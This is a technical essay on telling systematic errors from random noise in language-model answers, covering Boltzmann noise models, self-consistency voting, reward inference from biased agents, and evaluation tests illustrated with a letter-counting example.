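If an option's logit rises linearly with its value, with positive slope c, the softmax gives the Boltzmann formula with β = c/T. The best option then always has the highest logit, so greedy decoding never makes a mistake on a one-token answer. But when Qwen2.5-3B answers "1" for a word that contains the letter twice, a wrong count has the highest logit, which no positive c can produce. With only two options, c would have to be negative for that question. The linear premise therefore rules out systematic errors without testing for them.

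GPT-4o mini wrote out its reasoning before answering, so the temperature affected every token of the reasoning as well as the final letter, and it is hard to say what utility a word in the middle of a calculation has. If β were c/T, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would have doubled the estimate of β, but it rose by only 48%. The standard errors are about a third of the estimates, so this shortfall could be due to chance.

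The premise fails for one of the mathematics questions, which asks in what ratio to mix two alloys of copper and zinc to get equal amounts of each metal. The correct ratio is 2:1, which is not among the options, and the answer key lists 1:2. At temperature 0, GPT-4o mini chose "2:2" in 19 of 20 replies, in at least one case after calculating 2:1 and looking for the closest match. At temperature 1, it chose "2:2" 16 times and "1:2" four times.

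Huang and colleagues present this as a case where randomness helps. It does help when only one answer is drawn, because 20% of the 20 sampled answers match the key. Majority voting undoes the benefit, since the keyed answer wins a majority only 8.8% of the time when three of the 20 answers are drawn, and 3.2% of the time when five are drawn.

### One hundred questions

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 two-option questions, where a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The model answers 80 of them correctly in every greedy run and the other 20 incorrectly in every run. From the accuracy, the evaluator calculates

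β = ln(0.80 / 0.20) = ln 4 = 1.39

A second evaluator estimates β from how repeatable the answers are. Any two runs agree on all 100 questions, which under the Boltzmann model requires an infinite β. At β = 1.39, two runs would agree on only 68% of the questions. The same answers therefore give an estimate of 1.39 based on accuracy and an infinite estimate based on repeatability, and neither fits both measurements.

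The value β = 1.39 works well for predicting how the model will do on one attempt at similar new questions, because it was fitted to single-attempt performance. It fails to predict the results of several attempts. The table compares three models that all have 80% accuracy.

| Pattern of errors | Majority of five right | At least one of five right | All five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips: 80% on every question | 94.2% | 99.97% | 32.8% |
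| Fixed errors: 80 questions always right, 20 always wrong | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Mixed: 70 always right, 30 right a third of the time | 76.3% | 96.0% | 70.1% |

The figures in the second row also apply to errors that persist through resampling, so they are relevant even though nobody would take a vote among greedy runs. The first column of results matters to an operator deciding whether to pay for five samples per question. The second matters to someone who can recognise a right answer, such as a programmer with a set of tests, and the third to someone who will ask the same questions every day. If the errors are fixed, the noise model overestimates the first two columns and underestimates the third. In the mixed case, voting lowers accuracy by almost four points because the wrong answer usually wins on 30 of the questions.

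Repetition also makes the estimate of β look more precise than it is. With n independent answers and an accuracy of q, the standard error of β is

SE = 1 / √(n q (1 − q))

For 100 independent answers at 80% accuracy, the standard error of the log-odds of a correct answer is 0.25, and the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from 71% to 87%. If the evaluator asks each question ten times and treats all 1,000 answers as independent, the standard error falls to 0.08 and the interval narrows to 77% to 82%. But the extra 900 answers repeat the first 100, so they provide no new information about how the model would do on other questions.

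Survey statisticians correct for this problem by calculating an effective sample size. If an evaluator asks n questions m times each, and ρ is the correlation between repeated results on the same question, the data are worth about

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With ρ = 1, the 1,000 answers count as 100. With ρ = 0.5, they count as 182.

Repeatable errors distort estimates more when an evaluator fixes β and infers the model's values from its choices. Suppose a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry" every time, and the evaluator compares two hypotheses: the model values the right answer more than the wrong one by 1, or it values the wrong answer more by the same amount. With β = 1, a wrong answer is e times, or about 2.7 times, as likely under the second hypothesis. If the evaluator counts ten wrong answers as independent, the ratio becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The ten answers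 are only as much evidence as one, but the evaluator will conclude with near certainty that the model prefers the wrong answer.

### One costly mistake

So far, every question has had the same stakes. Suppose instead that a model answers 99 routine questions correctly, each with a difference in value of 1 between the options, and makes one repeatable error on a question where the difference is 10. The probability of these results is highest where

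99 / (1 + exp(β)) = 10 / (1 + exp(−10β))

The left side is the value that the Boltzmann model predicts will be lost on the routine questions. The right side is the value actually lost on the high-stakes question, which is almost exactly 10. A good fit has to balance the two, so it predicts about ten routine errors that never happened to account for one high-stakes error. The solution is β = 2.19, which implies 90% accuracy on the routine questions, even though the language model answered all of them correctly.

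The fit also predicts the mistake itself poorly. At β = 2.19, an error with a loss of 10 should happen about once in three billion attempts, but this one happens every time. If the model had given the same answers but this error had a loss of only 1, like the rest, the estimate of β would have been ln 99, or 4.6, with a predicted accuracy of 99%.

Repeatable errors distort competence estimates because the estimates assume that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, which may not hold for a miscount or a reversed fact. An evaluator who weights questions by importance should therefore expect one repeatable error on an important question to dominate the estimate of competence, β.

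### What voting does in practice

Self-consistency, which means taking the most common of several sampled answers, is a standard way to improve accuracy. It also tests the noise model, since random errors should cancel out. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled 64 answers at temperature 0.7 to each of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options. Bahuguna counted voting as backfiring on a question if a vote among all 64 answers was less accurate than a single sample.

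| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy of a 64-sample vote | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions where voting backfired | 56.6% | 65.7% |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions, but average accuracy rose slightly because a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 points. Bahuguna predicted that voting would lower accuracy on at least a third of questions, then tested that fixed prediction on 151 questions not used to form it.

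A single β for all questions fits Qwen badly. An accuracy of 34.2% on four options corresponds to β = 0.44. At that value, the right answer would win a 64-sample vote on about 80% of the questions, but it won on only 36.9%. Llama provides a weaker test because its accuracy is so close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its predicted vote accuracy is about 40%, and the actual figure is 31.3%.

The backfire rates alone do not prove that the errors are systematic. When a model guesses blindly among four options, one option will lead by chance in any set of 64 samples, and that option will be wrong three times out of four. A model that knew 12% of the answers and guessed on the rest would have the same single-sample accuracy as Qwen, and voting would backfire on about 66% of questions.

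The better evidence is how often a model was wrong when its samples agreed, since blind guesses do not agree. Of the 151 test questions, 43 fell in Qwen's highest band of agreement, and the most common answer was right on 51.2% of them. Llama had 21 questions in that band, and its most common answer was right on three (14.3%). Under the noise model, strong agreement should almost guarantee a right answer.

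Voting cannot make a stable failure worse, because accuracy is already zero, and Bahuguna's count of backfires leaves such questions out. His figures imply that there were few of them. For Qwen, the right answer won the vote on about 73 questions and voting backfired on 112, which leaves about 13 that the model never got right in 64 samples. On most of the questions it failed, the right answer appeared but a wrong answer was more common. These errors were systematic in the sense that more sampling could not fix them, but an operator with a reliable way to check answers could still have found the right ones.

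Bahuguna also measured how strongly Qwen favoured the letter it chose. When a sample disagreed with the most common answer, the chosen letter's logit typically exceeded the next-best letter's by at least 20.4, which corresponds to odds of about 700 million to one. Samples of the same question can therefore give nearly all the probability to different letters. The variation between samples comes from the written reasoning, which almost completely determines the final answer. If the logits measured how good each option is, they should not reverse so completely between samples, since the question and its right answer stay the same.

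Voting can also fail because the answers are too scattered, with no strong wrong favourite. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, compared a greedy answer with a vote among five samples on school and competition mathematics, using two models of up to a billion parameters. They split the effect of voting into two parts:

accuracy of vote = accuracy of greedy + help − harm

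Help is the share of questions that voting changes from wrong to right, and harm is the share that it changes from right to wrong. Harm ranged from 3% to 10.5% across eight combinations of model, number format and test, and help exceeded harm in seven of them. In the eighth, a compressed Qwen model answered 12.5% of questions correctly with greedy decoding and 9.5% with voting. That difference is only six questions out of 200, from a single set of samples, so it could easily disappear if the test were repeated.

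In between 80% and 90% of the harmful votes, the winning answer appeared in no more than two of the five samples. In roughly half of the harmful votes, the right answer was among the samples but lost. These were mostly narrow losses among scattered answers, so an evaluator who took every failed vote as proof of a fixed error would overcount fixed errors, which the noise model undercounts.

For questions that a model usually gets right, voting behaves much as the noise model predicts. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, took eight samples per question from open models with up to 32 billion parameters. When most of the samples were right, voting gave a wrong answer at most 0.2% of the time. When fewer than half were right, voting still gave the right answer in about 14% of cases for models that did not reason first and 10% for those that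 did, a difference that may be due to chance. Voting can recover the right answer in these cases only if at least one sample is right and the wrong answers are spread out, a property Althoubi measures with a collision index.

The number of questions in this difficult group matters more than the effect of voting within it. On the science questions that Bahuguna used, Qwen3-8B got fewer than half of its samples right on 47.0% of questions with reasoning off and 33.9% with it on. Under a noise model with a single β above zero, enough samples will eventually solve every question. That was wrong for many questions with Qwen3-8B in either setting. None of these voting studies covers the largest commercial models of 2026.

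### Inferring goals from biased choices

Researchers who infer goals from behaviour have studied the same problem with simulated agents, where they know both the true goal and the bias. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) built artificial worlds with ten states and two actions in each. A perfectly rational agent values each action by adding its immediate reward to the value of the state it leads to. Chan and colleagues changed one part of that calculation at a time. For example, a short-sighted agent ignores rewards beyond a certain number of steps, and an optimistic one overestimates the chance of good outcomes.

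A learner then watched the agent and updated its beliefs about 64 possible sets of rewards using Bayes' rule. Its score was

−log P(true reward | behaviour)

where lower is better. A learner that considered all 64 equally likely and ignored the behaviour would score ln 64, or 4.16. When the learner assumed Boltzmann noise with β = 10 and the agent actually had a systematic bias, the learner could do worse than if it had kept its initial beliefs and learned nothing.

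In a small grid world, for example, a short-sighted agent walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one is beyond its planning horizon. The Boltzmann learner assumes the agent considered both, so it infers that the nearby reward must be worth nearly as much as the larger one. If the agent starts again from the same place, it takes the same path, and the learner assigns a higher probability to this wrong conclusion, as in the calculation with ten wrong answers.

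A known bias can be informative. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver whose goal was one of four combinations of speed and safe driving. A driver who planned seven steps ahead always merged between two other cars, so a learner watching it gained almost no information about the goal, 0.004 out of a possible 1.386. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes went off the road to overtake, but only if speed mattered enough, and the learner gained 0.696. The error revealed something about the goal because it varied with the goal. A miscount caused by the tokenizer is less likely to vary in this way.

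The learner could benefit from an imperfect model of the bias. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength worked much better than assuming Boltzmann noise. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a fixed planning horizon and a steep discount on later rewards, was better than ignoring the bias. This is encouraging for researchers who add explicit bias terms to choice models, since nobody will know those terms exactly.

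How much a better model of errors helps depends on the kind of errors. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Hong, Bhatia and Dragan first prove that, for any set of observed choices from a continuous range of actions, there is an agent whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model but whose true reward is far from the inferred reward. The proof changes the agent's probabilities only at the exact actions the learner observed, and Hong and colleagues consider such an agent unlikely in practice.

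Their second result gives a guarantee under an extra condition:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[D(true behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour)]

The left side is the average squared distance between the inferred reward θ̃ and the true reward θ*. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the assumed model predicts what the agent does. Halving the divergence halves the largest possible error, so an imperfect improvement to the model is still worth making. In simulations and in data from people playing a landing game, small divergences did not lead to large reward errors.

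The condition is strong log-concavity, and c measures how strongly it holds. Roughly, making an option more rewarding should never make the agent choose it less. It also requires the agent's choices to respond to the reward. A model that gives the same wrong letter count whatever the reward does not satisfy the condition, so the guarantee does not cover such errors. Even where the condition holds, a repeatable mistake to which the assumed model gives almost no probability makes the divergence D very large. In the example with one serious mistake, D is about 22 on that question and 0.11 on each routine question.

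A well-chosen β can reduce the error that a bias causes, even without a model of the bias. Ghosal and colleagues had simulated agents pursue a known reward, fitted β to their choices, and then used that β to infer an unknown reward. Compared with the common default of β = 1, the fitted value improved the results for short-sighted agents and for agents that cared mainly about the single best moment. It did not help with optimistic agents, and a correct model of the bias often did much better than the fitted β. In a small test with seven people, fitting β helped when they demonstrated a task through an awkward interface. When they compared two options instead, they made so few mistakes that β hardly mattered.

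Underestimating β is safer than overestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues show that when a chooser always picks the best option, the true reward remains among the best explanations at any β. After a poor choice, however, the probability that the true reward assigns to that choice falls exponentially as β rises. A learner that assumes a high β therefore interprets the mistake as a preference, while one that assumes a low β stays uncertain. This matters for evaluating language models because identical answers in ten runs suggest a very high β, even if some of those answers are mistakes. In the example with 100 questions, the accuracy-based estimate of 1.39 is much safer than the infinite one.

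A model can fit an agent's behaviour closely and still yield the wrong goal. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, a Boltzmann model could closely match the behaviour of the most short-sighted agents, and the fitted β barely changed from one reward to another. The inferred rewards were still worse than those from a correct model of the bias, because many different rewards explained the behaviour about equally well.

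## Tests that separate bias from noise

To find out whether a wrong answer is systematic or random, an evaluator has to vary something and see whether the answer changes. The exception is the test that needs the least compute, which examines the probabilities behind a single answer. Wider tests vary the token draws, the wording, the order of the answer options, the suspected cause and finally the model. The conclusion applies only to the factors the evaluator has varied.

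### The gap between the top two answers

When the answer is a single token and the provider reveals token probabilities, the evaluator can compare the two most probable answers without repeating the question. A wrong answer with a probability of 95% points to bias, while one with 51% is close to a guess. The gap between the two probabilities also indicates whether a greedy answer is likely to change with server traffic. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several processors and batch sizes. Run-to-run variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

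Repeating the greedy run is a weaker check. Verma ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B, alone and in four batches. The output changed only in a batch of eight identical prompts, starting at token 58. The larger batches, of 32 and 128, all matched the solo run, so an evaluator who tried only those would have thought the output did not vary.

The gap can mislead if the evaluator doesn't add together the probabilities of different tokens for the same answer, such as "2" and "two". It can also mislead if the model reasons in writing first, because the probability of its final answer then mostly reflects that reasoning, as in Bahuguna's tests. Althoubi found that in Qwen3-8B, a high probability on the answer predicted a right answer with reasoning switched off and a wrong one with it switched on.

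### Resampling one prompt

The error is mostly bias if one wrong answer dominates the resamples, but much of it is noise if the answers vary and the right one comes up often.

Unanimous answers are weaker evidence than they seem. If an answer has probability p on each draw, the chance that it fills all n samples is pⁿ:

| Probability of the answer | All 15 samples | All 50 samples |
|---|---|---|
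| 0.80 | 4% | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 21% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 46% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 86% | 61% |

In the 15-sample test that Tan and colleagues used, an answer with a probability of 0.95 has a nearly even chance of appearing every time and so looking fixed. Fifteen identical answers rule out only probabilities below 0.82 with 95% confidence. An evaluator would need 299 identical answers to rule out probabilities below 0.99 with the same confidence.

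How much an occasional right answer matters depends on the purpose. If a model answers a two-option question wrongly 90% of the time, its bias is 1.62 and its variance is 0.18, so the error is mostly systematic whether or not the samples are unanimous. But someone who can recognise the right answer would find it within 15 samples 79% of the time, which would be impossible if the model were always wrong.

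When several wrong answers are possible, the evaluator also needs to know whether they coincide. Althoubi's collision index measures this. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, the index is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

If 12 of 15 wrong answers are identical and the other three are all different, C is 132/210, or 0.63. C is 1 for a self-consistent error and near 0 for a stable failure with widely scattered answers.

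The table assumes that the samples are independent once the probabilities for that question are known. A large data set makes it possible to check this. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from models of the GPT-4.1 family, which 53 participants in a graduate course had collected in runs of 50 samples, using prompts they wrote themselves. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, held back one run at a time and used the other runs of the same question to estimate how often the model gives each answer. They then simulated independent draws with those frequencies and calculated

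φ = simulated agreement on wrong answers / observed agreement on wrong answers

A φ of 1 means that a fixed preference on each question explains all of the agreement. φ was between 0.81 and 0.93 on multiple-choice science questions and between 0.59 and 0.78 on competition mathematics. The runs used different prompts, so the shortfall does not prove that samples within a run depend on one another. Allowing preferences to differ between runs in the simulation more than made up the shortfall in mathematics. In a separate test with one fixed procedure, five open models had a φ of about 1 on both kinds of question. For those models, the Boltzmann model's independence premise holds within a question, even though the preferred answer is wrong.

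### Averaging the noise away

Averaging many samples removes noise and leaves bias. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, used this to study questions that a model answers correctly in one language but not in others. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash often gives the wrong founding year for the organisation Kreeda Bharti when asked in Hebrew, but correctly gives 1992 when asked in Hindi, the only language in which the organisation has a Wikipedia article.

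Piratla and colleagues compare two explanations. If the model's logits for the possible answers in Hindi are α₁z, where z is a list of scores and α₁ a scale, its logits in Hebrew could be

- α₂z, with the same ranking of answers but usually a smaller scale (noise), or
- α₂z′, with a different answer at the top (bias).

The scale α has the same role as β in the Boltzmann formula, so under the noise explanation the model has the same best answer in both languages but departs from it at random more often in Hebrew. As the variance shrinks, the answers in the two languages should agree more often if the gap is noise and less often if it is bias.

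Lowering the temperature, the easiest way to reduce the variance, also shifted the answers. For Kreeda Bharti, Gemini gave 1991.7 ± 8.4 at the default temperature and 1986 ± 0 at temperature zero. For the year Lake Fucino was declared drained (1878), it gave 1875 ± 5 at temperature 1 and 1870 ± 0 at zero. Piratla and colleagues suggest that greedy decoding changes the earlier tokens on which the answer depends.

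If the figure after ± is a standard deviation, the Kreeda Bharti answers at the default temperature have a squared bias of 0.3², or 0.09, and a variance of 8.4², or about 71. At temperature zero, the squared bias is 6², or 36, and the variance is zero. An evaluator who looked only at greedy runs would conclude that the model firmly believes the wrong year, although the sampled answers centre on the right one. Removing the noise added a bias but still made a typical answer more accurate, because the greedy answer has the smaller total error.

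Piratla and colleagues therefore kept the default temperature and averaged ten answers per question. They tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language and on multiple-choice questions that mix languages. The difference between languages shrank steadily as they averaged more answers. They estimate that the error is noise on about 90% of the Wikipedia questions and 95% of the multiple-choice ones.

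These percentages measure agreement with the model's answer in the original language, not with the correct answer. If the model gives the same wrong year in Hindi and Hebrew, there is no gap between the languages, so the method does not count the error as bias. The test can show that translation mostly adds noise, but it cannot show that the model's errors are mostly noise.

### Rewording the question

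An error that survives rewording points to bias, while one that comes and goes with the phrasing is random across phrasings.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, measures how much of an inconsistency in a model's probability judgements survives rewording. In one item, several news sources with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. The model estimates the probability X that the plant will close. In separate conversations, it also estimates the probability that one of the newspapers is careful and the probability of closure if that newspaper is careful or careless. The correct values are 0.258 for a careful newspaper, 0.114 for closure if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The law of total probability then gives

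0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

The direct answer should match the total D that the model's other answers imply. Potash calls the difference in log-odds the residual:

r = logit P(X) − logit D, where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Potash asked some of the items in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". He then split the residuals into two parts:

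noise² = average over items of the variance of r across wordings

persistent² = average over items of (mean r)² − noise² / 3

The subtraction is necessary because averaging three wordings still leaves a third of the noise variance. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, even a perfectly coherent model would have item means that are typically about 0.29 from zero.

| Model | Mean size of residual, first wording | Noise | Persistent part (95% interval) |
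|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) |

Gemini and GLM have the same mean residual, but noise seems to make up about 96% of GLM's squared residual and 76% of Gemini's. Averaging several answers should therefore remove most of GLM's inconsistency but leave a larger share of Gemini's. These estimates come from only 83 comparisons and their intervals overlap, so the difference may not be real.

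For most of the models, the persistent part varied in sign and size from item to item. No single correction would remove it.

Potash asked each wording only once, so his noise estimate includes the variation between resamples as well as the effect of the wording. A small residual doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because a model can be coherent and wrong. But within every model, larger residuals went with larger errors (correlations of 0.40 to 0.62).

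A larger study changed the questions in more ways. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, with three variants for each of up to ten kinds of change, such as paraphrase, translation and added distracting text. Despite the title, the models answered the questions rather than judging other answers. Of 2,014 errors, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8, where 1 means all variants got the same answer.

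Consistency still helps predict whether an answer is correct. The paper's counts give an error rate of 5.8% for the consistent answers and 34% for the others. Most errors are nevertheless in the consistent group because it contains nearly 90% of all answers.

It is less clear how many of these consistent errors gave the same wrong answer in every variant. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova report that 77.7% did. But by their definition, a score of 1 requires identical answers, and raising the threshold from 0.8 to 1 removes only about 4% of the consistent errors, which implies a figure of about 96%. The two measures must count identical answers differently.

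A reworded question must also keep the same right answer for this test to work. One of the ten changes was negation, which reverses the question. A model that repeats its answer to the negated question may only have missed the word "not".

### Reordering the options

On multiple-choice questions, an evaluator can reorder the options without changing their wording. If the model picks the same wrong answer at its new letter, the error concerns the content. If it picks the same letter as before, the samples agreed because of the option's position.

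Ding shuffled the answer options on 48 graduate-level science questions, took 50 samples in the original order and 50 in each of two random orders, and scored the most common answer for each order. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.29 after shuffling, and the larger GPT-4.1's fell from 0.46 to 0.39. The most common answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of questions for the mini model and 56% for the larger one. Many answers that look like firm beliefs in a single order therefore depend partly on where the options appear.

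The figures on content are better evidence than the fall in accuracy, because with 48 questions the intervals for 0.50 and 0.29 overlap (0.35–0.65 and 0.19–0.41). Both models also chose D only about 15% or 16% of the time, whatever it contained. This position bias does not explain the fall in accuracy. Each letter was the right answer to 12 of the original questions, so avoiding D should lower accuracy by about the same amount in either order.

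Shuffling the options can also hide a position bias, such as Gemma's tendency to pick the first option, if the evaluator reports only the average. To detect this bias, the evaluator has to record the letter and the content of each chosen option separately.

### Changing the suspected cause

The previous tests show whether an error persists but not why. To test a suspected cause, the evaluator changes it and keeps everything else as similar as possible. For example, to test whether tokenization causes an error, the evaluator can change the token boundaries without changing the text. This change improved results on string tasks in the experiments described earlier.

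Piratla and colleagues used a similar intervention on the accuracy gap between languages, translating each question but keeping the names as written in the original language. For Gemini 2.0 models, this recovered 60% to 70% of the lost accuracy. The result complicates their account of the gap as noise, because much of the gap depends on how names are written. An error can vary across resamples and still have an identifiable cause, such as a name that the model only partly recognises in another script.

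Sometimes the change being tested never takes effect. Bahuguna tried to compare a hosted model with its reasoning mode on and off, but according to Althoubi, the provider accepted the setting and ignored it. The outputs were identical, which an evaluator could have mistaken for evidence that reasoning made no difference. Althoubi instead used open Qwen3 models, which run with or without written reasoning on the same weights, so differences in size or training data can't explain any change in the results.

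A successful intervention shows that the suspected cause contributes to the error, but not that it is the only cause. The intervention may also help for another reason.

### Comparing models

Few evaluators can afford to retrain copies of a model, so they compare different models, which is a less specific test. If only one model makes the error, the cause is probably particular to that model. If many do, the cause may be shared training data, a shared method or a flawed answer key.

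In the finance study, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared 159 consistent errors, 3.5 times the 45 expected if they failed independently. This does not prove a common bias, because difficult questions would produce shared errors even if each model failed for its own reasons. Ding's comparison is more informative because he looked only at questions that both models got wrong and checked whether they chose the same wrong option.

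| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The chance figures allow for each model's preference for particular letters. The excess was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. All four models got the same six of the 46 shared questions wrong. On one of these, the answer key lists B and every model chose D, so the mistake may be in the key. A wrong key would also produce an error that persists through every resample, wording and model.

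### Splitting the error by source

An evaluator can vary several of these factors at once and estimate how much each contributes. Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed to study test scores and human raters, does this with every combination of the factors.

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching, using several kinds of prompt. For each combination, they compared the standardised rating X with Y, a standardised measure of how much the teacher's students learned:

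e = (X − Y)² = μ + effects of model, prompt, item and transcript + their interactions + remainder

Here μ is the average error, and an item is one aspect of teaching. Hardy and Kim then estimated the share of the variation in e that comes from each source.

| Source of variation in the error | Median share |
|---|---|
| Item | 8% |
| Model | 7% |
| Prompt | 2% |
| Transcript | 2% |
| Model, item and transcript together | 19% |
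| Model, prompt and transcript together | 14% |
| Remainder | 24% |

If the model alone accounted for a large share of the variation, switching to a better model could reliably reduce the error. The same is true of the prompt. Both shares are small here, and much more of the variation comes from particular models performing poorly on particular transcripts. The estimates for some sources are very uncertain, though. For example, the 95% interval for the prompt's share runs from 0 to 58%.

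The method cannot detect an error that is the same everywhere, because it goes into μ and adds nothing to the variation. All the models can therefore share a large bias even when differences between models account for little of the variation. Hardy and Kim found signs of such a bias in other ways. The models' ratings were more like one another than like those of human experts. When the calculation kept the direction of the error, models tended to err in the same direction on the same item and transcript. Counting only unanimous ratings often made the match with student learning worse.

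The remainder is also ambiguous. It combines resampling noise with errors specific to one combination of model, prompt, item and transcript, which might recur every time. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, separates the two by repeating each combination. In his framework, the uncertainty of an average score has the form

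Var = σ²(question)/N + σ²(prompt)/V + … + σ²(repeat)/(N V M R)

for N questions, V prompts, M models and R repeats. Additional repeats shrink only the last term. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance and the prompt terms only 2.7%. With the same number of calls, asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error in the estimated score as a design that spread the calls over more questions and prompts. Repeats are still needed to learn whether one particular error is fixed, but they add little to an estimate of overall accuracy.

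### One miscounted word

Suppose an open model answers "2" when asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". An evaluator could apply the tests in this order. The results are invented to show the reasoning.

1. With greedy decoding and no written reasoning, the model gives "2" a probability of 93% and "3" a probability of 6%. The logit gap is about 2.7, so a change in batch size is unlikely to flip the answer.

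2. At temperature 1, the model answers "2" in 47 of 50 samples and "3" in the other three. The 95% interval for the probability of "2" is roughly 84% to 98%. If the model were guessing between the two answers, which is the worst that the Boltzmann model allows, the chance of 47 or more wrong answers would be about 2 in 100 billion.

3. The evaluator writes five new phrasings, keeping the word in lower case and after a space so that its tokens stay the same. The model answers "2" in 45 of 50 samples, ten for each phrasing.

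4. The question has no options to shuffle, so the evaluator checks for a habitual answer by asking about words with one, two and three r's. The model is usually right about words with one or two. It therefore does not answer "2" to everything, although it may still avoid "3".

5. The evaluator leaves the text unchanged but splits "strawberry" into one token per letter, and confirms that the model received the new tokens. It now answers "3" in 40 of 50 samples.

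6. A different model with the same tokenizer answers "3" almost every time with the normal tokens.

The error is systematic for this model across token draws and the tested phrasings. In the 50 samples of the original prompt, the bias is 1.77 and the variance is 0.11, so about 6% of the error is noise. Token boundaries contribute to the error but cannot be its only cause, because the other model handles them. The first model may have learned the wrong letter count for one of the tokens, or it may encode the right count but fail to use it, as some of the small models in Datta and colleagues' tests seemed to do.

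The tests don't show whether a retrained copy would make the same mistake. They also don't show why the new split helps, since unfamiliar tokens could change the model's processing in ways unrelated to spelling. The three correct answers in step 2 could come from a weak memory of the right count or from a general tendency to answer "3" occasionally. To find out which, the evaluator would have to check whether the model answers "3" more often for "strawberry" than for similar words with only two r's.

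## How much error is systematic as models grow and reason longer

The tests above classify one error at a time. To find out whether better models will still make repeatable errors, an evaluator has to measure thousands of errors and see how the systematic share changes with model size and reasoning length. Published measurements seem to conflict on whether errors become more or less repeatable as models improve, partly because they use measures that give different results for the same answers.

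### Model size and self-consistent errors

Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors in five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. They used science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA, and applied their test of 15 samples at temperature 0.5 to each wrong greedy answer. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly, so their share of all errors went up.

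A steady count doesn't mean that the same errors persist. Suppose that at temperature 0.5 a small model gives a certain wrong answer 80% of the time and a larger one gives it 99%. The small model's error would rarely pass the 15-sample test, while the larger model's usually would. Part of the trend could therefore come from larger models giving more consistently the wrong answers that smaller models already tended to give.

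Tan and colleagues also tested whether existing methods could detect these errors. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, with the classifiers trained on TriviaQA.

| Detection method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
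|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Classifier on the model's internal activity | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal activity | 0.83 | 0.94 |

Semantic entropy groups ten sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are across the groups. Across four models and both sets of questions, it scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors and between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent ones. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition of self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues selected these errors because the samples agreed, so their entropy is close to zero, while samples of a right answer sometimes differ. The classifier's lower score is more informative because its inputs don't include agreement between samples.

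The last row uses a second model that processes the first one's answer. The idea came from the 9.6% overlap between Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors and those of Llama3.1-70B. If two models rarely make the same mistakes, one may help detect the other's. A larger second model may also help because it contains more knowledge. When Qwen2.5-7B answered the SciQ questions, a classifier using its activity scored 0.825, one using Llama3.1-70B's activity scored 0.874, and the combination scored only slightly higher, at 0.879.

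The small second models are a better test of the idea. A 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.813 alone, below Qwen's score, but adding it raised the combined score to 0.845. Adding a Qwen model of the same size raised it to 0.836. The larger gain from a different family is consistent with the families making different systematic errors, but the difference is small.

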